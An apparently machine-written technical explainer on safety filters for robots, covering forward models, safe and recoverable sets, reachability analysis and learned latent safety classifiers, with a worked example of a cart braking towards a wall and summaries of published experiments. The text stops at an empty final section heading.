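# Safety classifiers that screen a robot's candidate actions, and what it takes to verify them

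## What the filter does and where it sits in the control loop

A safety filter is a program that runs on a robot alongside its ordinary controller and checks each action before the motors carry it out. It lets safe actions through and blocks, replaces or alters the others. In many safety filters, a forward model predicts the state that an action would lead to, and a state classifier classifies that state as safe or unsafe. The filter lets the action through only if the predicted state is classified as safe. Control engineers have worked on filters like these for several decades, under names such as run time assurance and shielding, mostly for machines whose physics they could write down. In newer filters, neural networks do the prediction, the classification or both, often from camera images.

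### The control loop

In each control cycle, a robot's computer reads the sensors, chooses an action and sends it to the motors. The cycle repeats perhaps every tenth or fiftieth of a second. An action, or control input, is whatever the computer can set directly within one cycle, such as a motor torque, a steering angle or an acceleration. The state is a set of quantities sufficient to predict what happens next. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, counts the robot's surroundings as part of the state. For a cart rolling towards a wall, the state is its speed and its distance from the wall. For an arm clearing a table, the state includes the joint angles and speeds and the position of every cup the arm might knock over. The robot has to work out the cups' positions from camera images.

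Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write one step of the process as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

where x(k) is the state at cycle k, u(k) is the action, and w(k) is noise that nobody can predict exactly. The function f is the robot's true dynamics, and a forward model is an approximation of it.

The nominal controller proposes actions to carry out the task. It may be a hand-written feedback rule, a neural network or a person with a joystick; *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) allows for all three. The filter sits between the nominal controller and the motors. It takes the current state and the proposed action, and outputs the action that the robot executes.

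A filter has to predict the consequences of an action because an unsafe action rarely causes harm immediately. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle is wrong for a bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road afterward, but it may be in a position from which no steering can keep it there.

### One cycle, with numbers

In each cycle of a predictive filter, the nominal controller proposes one or more candidate actions. For each candidate, the forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The state classifier then classifies each predicted state as safe or unsafe. The controller picks among the candidates that passed, usually choosing the one that serves the task best. If none passed, the robot runs a fallback, such as braking to a stop. The next cycle starts from fresh sensor readings.

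Many filters check only one candidate action, which makes the rule shorter. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) describe a filter that accepts the action if it leads to a recoverable state, meaning one from which a backup policy can still keep the robot out of failure. Otherwise, the filter applies the backup policy.

A cart is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 1.3 m away. It can brake or accelerate at 2 m/s², and it chooses a new action every 0.1 s. A cart moving at speed v with maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so from 2 m/s it needs 4/4 = 1.0 m. The nominal controller proposes three candidates for the coming cycle: brake, hold speed, or accelerate. The forward model is basic mechanics. For each candidate, the classifier checks whether the distance left after this cycle is at least the distance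 the cart would then need to stop.

| Action for 0.1 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance to stop from there | Total needed | Verdict at 1.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.19 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m | 1.00 m | pass |
| Hold speed | 0.20 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.20 m | pass |
| Accelerate | 0.21 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m | 1.42 m | refuse |

None of the three predicted states is a collision, so a classifier that checked only for contact would allow the cart to accelerate. The filter rejects that action because it would leave the cart 1.09 m from the wall, and the cart would then need 1.21 m to stop.

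Suppose the controller picks the faster of the two actions that passed, holding speed. One cycle later the cart is 1.1 m from the wall, still moving at 2 m/s. Holding speed for another cycle before braking would take 1.2 m, so now only braking passes. If the cart keeps braking, it stops 10 cm short of the wall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses a car driving straight at a wall as a running example and derives the same stopping condition as the one in the table, in different units.

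A robot arm running a large learned policy can go through the same cycle. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, built such a filter in simulation for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. At each decision, the policy outputs a chunk of ten actions covering half a second, and the robot executes five of them before querying the policy again. The policies are partly random, so sixteen random seeds give sixteen candidate chunks. The simulator serves as the forward model. The filter saves the simulator's state, runs the first chunk, and checks for violations, such as a shove of more than 5 mm to an object the task does not involve, or a contact force above 200 N. If it finds none, the robot executes that chunk. If it finds any, the filter simulates the other fifteen and takes the chunk with the fewest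 predicted violations. When all sixteen look unsafe, it also tries two stock motions, a straight lift and a lift away from the nearest object the task does not involve.

On LIBERO-10, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, the filter raised the share of episodes without violations from 70.5% to 94.0% for the policy π0.5, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. This gain relied on a forward model that was an exact copy of the simulated world, and no physical robot has such a model of its surroundings.

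The check was also slow, averaging 0.3 to 0.4 s when the first chunk was clean and 5 to 8 s when it was not. The robot spends only 0.25 s carrying out each decision, and a filter inside the control loop has to finish within the cycle. The cart travels 0.2 m in every 0.1 s of delay, twice the margin by which holding speed passed.

### Explicit and implicit filters

The filters described so far are explicit, meaning that they predict what will follow from an action and then check that prediction. An implicit filter scores the action directly, without predicting its outcome. Its core is usually a safety critic, a trained network that takes the state and the proposed action and returns one number. Bolla makes the same distinction between methods that learn to score candidates and methods that predict what follows from them.

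For the cart, an explicit filter predicts that accelerating will leave the cart 1.09 m away at 2.2 m/s, then compares that distance with the stopping distance. A perfect critic, given the current state and "accelerate", would return only −0.12, because the cart would be 0.12 m short of the room it needs to stop. It would return 0.10 for holding speed and 0.30 for braking. Two perfect filters would reach the same verdicts, but an engineer can compare the explicit filter's prediction with where the cart actually is one cycle later. Nothing the engineer can measure that soon corresponds to the critic's score. The critic's weights also encode the physics learned in training, so if the cart takes on a heavier load, somebody may have to retrain the critic, whereas the explicit filter needs a new value for the braking power.

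The two forms can share the same trained critics, as they do in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's "critic-only" mode, the critic scores the current state and the proposed action. In its "dynamics lookahead" mode, a world model (a forward model learned from data, here from images) predicts the next state in its compressed representation, and the critic then scores the best action available from that state. In either mode, a low score makes the robot switch to the safest action the critic can find.

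In one of the simulated tasks, a humanoid robot must put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. Each setting ran for 50 episodes. With no filter, the robot violated this constraint for an average of 4.98 time steps per episode. When DINO, a pre-trained vision network, encoded the images, the critic alone reduced the average to 3.52 and lookahead reduced it to 1.86. With R3M, a different vision network, the critic alone reduced it to 1.88, but lookahead gave 8.14, which is worse than no filter. The world model's predictions were visibly poorer with R3M. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from only 50 episodes of one task, and other encoders gave mixed results. The reversal still matters because an extra prediction step helps when the prediction is good but can leave the robot worse off than having no filter when it is bad.

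Older work can define these terms differently. Hobbs and colleagues call a filter implicit if it simulates the backup manoeuvre while the robot runs, and explicit if it compares the state with a safe region that engineers worked out beforehand. The cart's filter contains a formula for the safe region, so it is explicit in both senses. A filter that simulates a braking manoeuvre while the robot runs is explicit in Bolla's sense but implicit in Hobbs's.

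### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Hsu and colleagues argue that safety filters that look unrelated share three parts. The monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe. The intervention scheme determines what happens to an action that fails. The fallback is a control strategy designed only for safety. In the cart's filter, the forward model and the stopping comparison form the monitor, the refusal is the intervention, and full braking is the fallback.

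A monitor may be value-based, evaluating a function that encodes safety, or rollout-based, explicitly predicting what the robot could do next. The simplest intervention is a switch, which discards the proposed action and applies the fallback. Other interventions make the smallest change needed for the action to be acceptable. If the cart's controller proposes only an acceleration of 2 m/s², a switch would brake, while a filter of the second kind would reduce the acceleration to about 0.93 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop.

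Under Hsu and colleagues' definition, an action passes the monitor only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe after that action. Safety then follows by induction. Suppose the cart can stop in time now. If an action passes, the cart can still stop in time after taking it. If the action fails, the cart brakes instead, which also leaves it able to stop in time. The cart can therefore stop in time at every later cycle, even though the monitor looks ahead only one action plus one braking manoeuvre. Hsu and colleagues prove the general version, which holds for every possible nominal controller, including one designed to hit the wall. The fallback must always remain available, even if the robot never uses it.

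Another, more practical example is a mobile robot in a building it has no map of. Its filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake to a halt within the space its sensors have already found to be free. If the robot starts at rest in free space, it stays safe, provided that it knows its own position and dynamics, nothing else in the building moves, and the sensors never report free space where there is an obstacle. All guarantees in this field hold only within an operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work.

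### Why designers keep safety apart from the task

The case for a separate filter, rather than a single controller trained to do the task and stay safe, is partly mathematical. Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, one that overrides only the actions that would make failure unavoidable in the worst case, designers can optimise the task controller without considering safety and still get the best performance that safety permits. The filter needs no information about the task. However, they acknowledge that nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. Real filters block some safe actions, and in the extreme case the robot never moves, which keeps it perfectly safe but unable to do its task.

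Hobbs and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the controller behind it, because the verification can ignore the task. Verifying the mechanism doesn't take more work when the controller becomes more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. They add that a filter should increase confidence in a system, but it doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the controller to begin with.

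In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, on expert demonstrations of air hockey and tested it on a physical robot with and without a separate safety layer. The layer uses the robot's equations of motion to convert each movement the policy proposes into one that respects the limits, such as keeping the arm from hitting the table. Without the layer, the policy violated the limits heavily, even though the demonstrations included safe play, and the violations grew as fine-tuning went on. With the layer, the robot stayed within the limits and scored more often. The experiment covered only one task, and its limits were ones that engineers could write as equations.

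The filter and the policy are not always fully separate, because a filter that works correctly can still make the policy worse at its task. A learned policy behaves sensibly in situations that resemble its training data, but each correction by the filter can move the robot into one that does not. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this effect and proposes more varied demonstrations as a remedy.

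Filters have become more important because a single vision-language-action model can now attempt a broad range of tasks from instructions in ordinary language. Such models often work as black boxes without formal safety guarantees, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026). No one can list in advance all the scenes and instructions they will meet, let alone check their behaviour in each, but a filter is a smaller thing to check.

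Before people can rely on such a filter, somebody has to show that its forward model, its sensor readings and its classifier are all accurate enough. Wabersich and colleagues note that all the main methods depend on a model of the dynamics, and they count deriving and verifying one among the most time-consuming parts of the design. If a wet floor cuts the cart's braking to 1.5 m/s², for example, it needs 1.33 m to stop and hits the wall even if it brakes at once. But the cart can also hit the wall when the forward model is flawless. If the distance sensor reads 1.3 m when the true distance is 1.15 m, holding speed passes the check, although the cart would then need 1.2 m to stop. And if the classifier rejects only states in which the cart is already touching the wall, accelerating passes too.

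## Failure states, unsafe states and recoverable states

A classifier that rejects only contact with the wall may detect every contact and still allow the robot to enter a state from which it can't avoid hitting the wall. This happens because the designer built the classifier to recognise the wrong set of states.

### The failure set and the safe set

The failure set, written F, contains the states the robot must never enter. Engineers choose it for each application. Hsu and colleagues give as examples a car driving off the highway, a drone falling out of the sky and a prosthetic limb forcing its user's joint past its range of motion. For the cart, F contains every state in which the distance to the wall is below zero.

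In many states outside F, failure is already unavoidable. Suppose a drone is 10 m from the middle of a wide wall and flying straight at it at 15 m/s, and its motors can accelerate it by at most 5 m/s² in any direction. It needs 22.5 m to stop. If it swerves instead, it reaches the wall in about two thirds of a second, having moved only about 1.1 m sideways. The drone is still outside F because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't avoid the crash.

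A safe set is a set of states outside F that the robot, once inside, can stay within forever. A robot usually has many safe sets. The largest, the maximal safe set, contains every state from which some choice of actions avoids F forever. All other states are unsafe, including F itself and states like the drone's, where failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. Since a state outside F may still be unsafe, a filter that checks only one predicted state needs a classifier that recognises a safe set.

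Even a simple machine can be in an unsafe state well before it reaches a failure state. Wabersich and colleagues use a pendulum that a motor balances upright, with a mass of 2 kg on a 1 m rod. The pendulum may lean up to 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, but the motor's maximum torque of 3 N·m can hold it still only up to about 8.6 degrees. If the pendulum is at rest at 10 degrees, it is still within the limit, but the motor can't stop it from falling past 17 degrees.

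The cart is in the same situation after accelerating for one cycle, when it is 1.09 m from the wall and needs 12 cm more than that to stop. If it brakes fully from then on, a check that tests only for contact passes the next seven predicted states. The eighth is inside the wall, whichever action the controller proposes, and the cart hits at about 0.7 m/s.

### Controlled invariance

A robot may run for hours, and no filter can check an endless sequence of future states. Engineers replace the endless check with a condition on single steps. A set S is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, the robot has at least one action that keeps the next state in the set. In symbols, with U for the actions the robot can take:

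for every x in S there is a u in U such that f(x, u) is in S

From every state in a controlled-invariant set, the robot has at least one action that keeps it in the set. A robot that starts in the set can therefore stay there forever, so the set is a safe set if it contains no failure state.

The cart's rule passes this test. Its set contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2b). Braking for a cycle of length t moves the cart vt − bt²/2 closer to the wall and shortens the stopping distance by the same amount, from v²/(2b) to (v − bt)²/(2b). A cart that could stop before the cycle can therefore still stop after it. The set of all states outside F fails the test because it contains states just short of the wall from which every action ends in a collision.

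The union of two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because each state can still use the action that kept it in its original set, so a single largest safe set exists. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes this set for a small car on a race track. The car must keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so it can never stop and must steer to stay on the track. At higher speeds, the safe set shrinks further from the track's edges because the car needs more room to slow down or turn.

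All of this concerns the state at the end of each cycle. At 15 m/s the drone covers 1.5 m in a tenth of a second, so it could pass through a thin wall between checks. Hsu et al. and Wang et al. both warn that designers must also ensure safety between time steps. Mootz et al. do so by labelling a state as a failure if the robot entered the failure set at any point during the action that led to that state.

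### The safety value

The safety value V(x) turns membership of the maximal safe set into a number. It is the worst safety margin that the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. It satisfies a recursion:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The term l(x) is the margin in the present state, usually the distance to the failure set, and is negative inside that set. For the cart, l(x) is the distance to the wall. The forward model supplies f(x, u), the state after action u, and V(f(x, u)) is the safety value there. Taking the maximum over u means the robot picks the action that leaves it safest. Taking the minimum with l(x) makes V negative in any failure state, however safe the later states are. The maximal safe set is the set of states where V is zero or more.

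For the cart at 1.09 m and 2.2 m/s, l is 1.09. Braking leads to a state with a safety value of −0.12, holding speed leads to one with −0.34, and accelerating leads to one with −0.58. The highest of these is −0.12. The current state's safety value is the smaller of that and l, which is −0.12, so the state is unsafe.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it iteratively. It starts with V equal to l everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, and each pass takes one more future cycle into account. For the cart's state, the value starts at 1.09, falls to 0.04 after seven passes, and becomes negative on the eighth. It settles at −0.12 after the eleventh pass, when the braking cart would have come to rest. Control engineers call this kind of computation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis.

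The perfect critic's scores for the cart come from the same recursion. An action's score is the smaller of the current margin and the safety value of the state it leads to.

### Why computation stops at about six variables

The cart has only two state variables, and a short formula gives its safety value. Most robots have no such formula, so engineers compute V at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. The result is an approximation, since exact values would require an infinitely fine grid (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, 2026).

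The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) works this out for 101 points per variable. Two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸, and six need more than 10¹², so storing a single number per point for six variables takes several terabytes. A robot arm has at least two variables per joint, an angle and a speed, so an arm with seven joints has at least 14. Objects in the scene, such as cups on a table, add more.

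Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at five or six. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports that a computation for a vehicle with six state variables took over 115 hours, even on a coarsened grid. The controller that used the result crashed before finishing three laps of the track because interpolation between the coarse grid points was too imprecise. The paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison may not show the grid at its best, but the computation time agrees with the arithmetic.

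Faster hardware speeds up problems below the limit but doesn't raise the limit much. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, used 31 points per variable to solve a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 ms on one graphics processor, fast enough to repeat in every control cycle. With 51 points per variable, a four-variable solve took 0.22 s. They state that the exponential growth remains, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026) makes the same point about memory. For larger systems, researchers since Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, have trained neural networks to approximate the value.

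### Recoverable with a particular fallback

If every control strategy is allowed, the recoverable states are exactly the maximal safe set. An engineer who cannot compute that set can check something narrower, namely whether one particular fallback would keep the robot safe from a given state. Mootz and colleagues define the recoverable set C in this way:

C = { x : the states x₀, …, x_H are all outside F, and x_H is in T }

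Here x₀ is the state x, and the later states are those the robot passes through if it runs the fallback for H steps. T is a set of non-failure states within which the fallback can keep the robot indefinitely. For the cart, the fallback is full braking, and T contains every state in which the cart is at rest short of the wall.

Checking the fallback is much easier than checking every possible action sequence. With three possible actions per cycle, the cart has 177,147 sequences over eleven cycles, but the filter simulates only the fallback and checks each state along it for contact. Although a contact check is useless on a single predicted state, it is enough here because the fallback ends somewhere the robot can stay.

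The set C is also controlled invariant. If the robot starts in C and follows the fallback for one step, the fallback run from its new state is the original run without the first state, plus one more state at the end. That last state lies in T because the fallback never leaves T, so the robot's new state is also in C.

Relying on a single fallback makes the safe set smaller, since a state it can't recover from may be recoverable by some other strategy. If the cart's fallback braked at 1 m/s² instead of 2, it would need 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. The filter would then reject the cart's starting state, 1.3 m from the wall, although braking at 2 m/s² would stop it with 30 cm to spare. In the pendulum example, Wabersich and colleagues built an elliptical safe set around one simple feedback controller, covering about 17% of the permitted combinations of angle and speed. The set they computed on a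 grid contains that ellipse and is visibly larger, and the filter using it intervened less. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* (2020) applied fallback simulation to a quadrotor, an industrial arm and a walking exoskeleton, and examined how the quality of the fallback affects how conservative the filter is.

### Standing still and spilling

If nothing else in a building moves, the states in which the robot is at rest and touching nothing form a safe set, so a robot that never moves meets the definition. Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot may not satisfy some customers. A manufacturer's claim that its robot never leaves a safe set therefore means little unless we know how large the set is. Being at rest is also not always safe, as the pendulum at 10 degrees shows.

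Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to define with an equation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The failure set contains the states in which sweets have already spilled. A state in which the arm has pulled the bottom of the bag up too fast is also unsafe, because the sweets will spill even if the arm then slows down or tilts the bag back. Since there is no formula for how close the bag is to spilling, Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled observations and used its output as l(x).

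Whether V is negative depends only on where l is negative, so a classifier that gets the sign of l right everywhere still yields the right safe set. But the values lose their physical scale. A value of 0.10 meant 10 cm for the cart, but it has no such meaning for the bag.

Defining the failure set also requires a choice that people may dispute. In a cluttered-table task, Nakamura and colleagues let the robot touch, push and tilt objects as long as none toppled. Bolla's filter counted it as a violation if the robot pushed an object outside the task by more than 5 mm. The same push can therefore be acceptable under one definition and a failure under the other, and improving the classifier or the forward model would not settle which definition is right.

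### Other people

The robot chooses its own actions but not those of the people around it. Engineers add such influences to the dynamics as a disturbance d, so that the next state is f(x, u, d). The disturbance also covers wind, worn motors and errors in the model. The cautious approach treats it as an opponent:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The robot picks its best action, and the disturbance then does the worst it can within a set D of possibilities.

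If a pedestrian who may walk towards the cart at up to 1.5 m/s replaces the wall, and the cart cannot reverse, even a parked cart is unsafe because the pedestrian can walk into it. The maximal safe set is then empty. The designer can fix this by counting contact as a failure only while the cart is moving. From 2 m/s, the cart takes one second and 1 m to stop. The pedestrian covers 1.5 m in that second, so the cart needs a gap of 2.5 m. With a gap of half a metre, it may travel at no more than about 0.56 m/s.

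In a dense crowd, this reasoning can make a robot stop where a person would walk through without trouble. In three seconds each pedestrian could move up to 4.5 m in any direction, and the regions they might occupy soon cover every path, so the planner finds no safe way forward. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. People get through crowds because they expect others to make room, and a robot can do the same only if its model of people includes that cooperation. Its safety then depends on people behaving as the model predicts. *Don't Risk It!* (2026), on robots that navigate crowds by laser scanner, still treats freezing, like collisions, as something to prevent.

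### Every disturbance, or most of them

A worst-case, or robust, guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances from the set D. A probabilistic guarantee requires only that the robot stay out of F with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ and an assumed distribution of disturbances.

Suppose the cart's braking varies between 1.5 m/s² on a wet floor and 2 m/s² on a dry one. A worst-case filter requires the wet-floor stopping distance on every floor, which is 1.33 m at a speed of 2 m/s. If an oil spill cuts braking to 1 m/s², the guarantee no longer applies, because that disturbance is outside D. Now suppose that only one floor in a thousand is wet. A filter that requires only 1 m can then meet a 99.9% guarantee, but on a wet floor the cart crashes whenever it starts braking with only 1 m left. Hsu and colleagues raise this objection to statistical safety for self-driving cars, which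 may fail systematically in some rare condition and still count as safe on average. They consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where the stakes are lower.

The period that δ covers matters just as much, because some methods bound the risk for each time step instead of the whole mission. A robot that runs ten cycles per second completes 36,000 in an hour, so a one-in-a-million chance of failure per cycle becomes about a 3.5% chance per hour if the cycles are independent.

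Learned filters may offer neither guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues use a recursion that allows the forward model's predictions to be random and averages the safety value over them. If an action leads to a value of 0.3 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the average is 0.1 and the action passes, even though it has an even chance of ending in a state where failure is unavoidable. They note that a designer could make the filter more conservative by using the worst of several sampled predictions instead of the average.

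## How the state classifier is made

Engineers can write the state classifier as a rule, like the cart's stopping test, or train it on labelled examples, as Nakamura and colleagues did for the open bag of sweets.

### Written rules

A written rule usually takes the form of a margin function, a formula for the margin l(x). The typical choice is the signed distance. As Hsu and colleagues define it, this is the distance to the nearest failure state or, inside the failure set, minus the distance to the nearest state outside it. For a car that must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, the signed distance is

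l(x) = √(p² + q²) − 0.5

where p and q are the car's coordinates measured from the obstacle's centre. A car 1 m from the centre has a margin of 0.5 m, and one that has driven to 0.3 m from the centre has a margin of −0.2 m. Nakamura and colleagues used p² + q² − 0.5² for a car like this. That formula has the same sign everywhere and so describes the same failure set, but at 1 m it gives 0.75, which is not a distance.

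Computing the margin for a limit on force, speed or tilt takes only subtraction. Bolla's limit of 200 N on contact force gives the margin l = 200 − F, where F is the force in newtons. The race car that had to keep its speed v between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s has the margin min{v − 0.1, 1.5 − v}. In one simulation, Nakamura and colleagues counted a block as fallen once it was within 1 radian of the ground, so its margin is its angle to the ground in radians minus 1. An upright block has a margin of 0.57, and the margin reaches zero when the block leans about 33 degrees from vertical.

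To enforce several rules together, an engineer can take the smallest of their margins, which becomes negative as soon as the robot breaks any one rule. The margins must first be put on a common scale, for example by expressing each as a fraction of its limit. Otherwise a comfortable clearance of 0.5 m counts as smaller than a force margin of 50 N, simply because 0.5 is less than 50.

An engineer can trace a rule's verdict to its cause. If the filter stops an arm because the predicted force is 212 N, either the limit was too low, the force sensor was wrong, the forward model was wrong, or the arm was about to push too hard. The engineer can check each possibility separately.

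But a rule needs a value for every quantity in it. The simulator supplied the block's tilt, which a physical robot would have to estimate from images. For the opaque bag of sweets, the robot would need the position of each sweet inside, and someone would still have to write the formula.

### From recordings to a latent safety filter

Nakamura and colleagues began with 1,300 recordings of a robot arm handling the bag, filmed by one camera facing the table and another on the wrist. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. The other 300 were demonstrations, half of which ended in a spill.

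They trained a world model on these recordings, using no labels for what counts as safe. An existing vision network, DINOv2, turns each image into a latent z, a compressed representation with 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches. A second network takes the latents and actions from the last three frames and predicts the next latent. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted latent and the one DINOv2 produces from the real next frame.

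One of the researchers then spent about 2.5 hours going through the recordings and marking the frame at which each failure began. All later frames counted as failed and all earlier ones as safe.

With these labels, the team trained the failure classifier, a small network that takes a latent and returns a score l(z). Training minimises a penalty for each frame:

safe frame: max{0, δ − l(z)}

failed frame: max{0, δ + l(z)}

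δ is a small positive number. If δ is 0.75, a safe frame that scores 0.9 gets no penalty and one that scores 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.55, while a failed frame that scores 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.95. If δ were zero, a network that scored every frame as zero would get no penalty. Training averages the penalty over safe frames and failed frames separately, so that the few failed frames count as much as the many safe ones.

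This classifier recognises only spills that have already happened. To find the states from which a spill is unavoidable, the team had to compute the safety value. The latent contains too many numbers for a grid to cover, so they used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. One network learns to estimate the safety value, and another, the fallback policy, learns to choose the action with the highest value. Each practice run starts from the latent of a recorded frame and continues inside the world model, so the arm spills nothing during this stage. The runs are short, at most 25 steps in one of the simulated tasks, because longer chains of predictions drift from the recordings.

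On the robot, an action passes if the safety value of the predicted latent is above 0.3, a threshold that leaves some room for error. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

### The discounted recursion

The value network learns from a modified version of the safety recursion:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over u of E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the predicted next latent, E is the average over the model's predictions if they are random, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

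Without the discount γ, the recursion can have many solutions. Suppose the cart is at rest 1 m from the wall and its safest action is to stay there. The original recursion is then V = min{1, V}, which holds for every V up to 1, including −5. A grid computation that starts from V = l reaches the right answer, 1, but a neural network starts from random weights and could settle on any of the other solutions. With the discount, the equation becomes V = (1 − γ) + γ min{1, V}, and its only solution is 1.

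The discount also changes the values, because it gives weight to the margins before the failure. The cart that accelerated until it was 1.09 m from the wall at 2.2 m/s has a true safety value of −0.12. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value is −0.07. With γ = 0.9, it is +0.28, so a filter that accepts any positive value would treat the cart as safe even though it can no longer avoid failure. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.9999, which leaves the value at −0.12. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted versions for changing the meaning of the value in this way and proposes one that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

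### How well it worked

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around an obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so they could compute the true safe set on a grid and compare the filter's classifications with it. The filter used images and the car's heading. It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, for an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 means no mistakes. A network trained in the same way on the car's true position scored 0.987. From 250 states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle, the image-based fallback policy avoided it 240 times, and the policy that used the true position avoided it 246 times.

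In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling blocks still toppled one in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and the arm completed the task safely in all other runs. An alternative critic, which estimated the probability of failure, was very sensitive to its threshold. At one setting, the arm toppled blocks in 28% of runs. At a stricter setting, this fell to 22%, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

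The team tested the filter on the physical arm with a policy they had deliberately trained badly, using demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. If the filter had no effect, a gap this large would appear in about 3% of such experiments, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

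The team also had the arm replay a movement known to cause a spill, using bags new to the filter. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from the usual red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with plain and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the vision network recognised the new bags well enough but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

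### Why two classes give a poor distance

Once a safe frame scores above δ, raising its score further doesn't reduce the training penalty. The labels don't distinguish a bag lying flat on the table from one about to spill, so nothing in training makes the flat bag score higher.

This matters little if the filter only switches between the task policy and the fallback, because the switch depends only on which side of the threshold a state is on. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted a filter that makes the smallest adequate change to an action. They used the value as a control barrier function, a safety score that may shrink only gradually. An action passes if it keeps at least a fixed fraction of the safest action's score. If the safest action scores 0.40 and the fraction is 0.85, the filter accepts any action that scores at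 least 0.34 and picks the one closest to what the policy proposed. This filter therefore needs a value that measures how much less safe one action is than another.

Suppose the cart's classifier returned 1 whenever the cart was clear of the wall and −1 on contact. From 1.3 m, it would correctly score braking and holding speed as 1 and accelerating as −1. But the true margins are 0.30 for braking and 0.10 for holding speed, and the scores would not show this difference until the next cycle, when holding speed would score −1.

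Mathematicians measure how abruptly a function can change by its Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope between any two points. *CrossSafe* (2026), like Hsu and colleagues, defines the margin as a function for which this constant is finite. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a bound on the constant of the safety value:

L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ L_f) }

The constants belong to the value, the margin and the forward model, and the bound requires γ L_f to be below 1. With the paper's discount of 0.995, two nearby states may move apart by at most about 0.5% per step. The paper acknowledges that contact between objects can break this condition. The bound shows that a smooth margin leads to a smooth value, but not that a steep margin must lead to a steep value, so the case against two-class classifiers rests mainly on the experiments.

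The remedy uses the same safe-or-failed labels and adds two terms to the training penalty. One rewards a higher average score for safe frames than for failed ones. The other, a gradient penalty, picks random points on straight lines between safe and failed latents and penalises the classifier if the slope of its score there differs from a small target. The original penalty remains, with δ set to zero, so that the score still changes sign at the boundary of the failure set. The remedy also changes the critic's training so that half of its practice runs follow the task policy, because a critic trained only on cautious actions gives poor estimates for the actions it will have to evaluate.

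In simulation, the gradient penalty cut the largest jump in the score between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, and classification was as accurate as before. On the physical arm, the researchers ran each filter 60 times from three starting positions with a policy that had learned both good and bad grasps:

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
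| Switch to the fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest change, without the gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest change, with the gradient penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Every filter prevented spills, but the arm did more of its task only with the smoother margin. The margin's values still have no physical scale, because the gradient penalty controls their slope only per unit of distance in latent space.

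### Few failures to learn from

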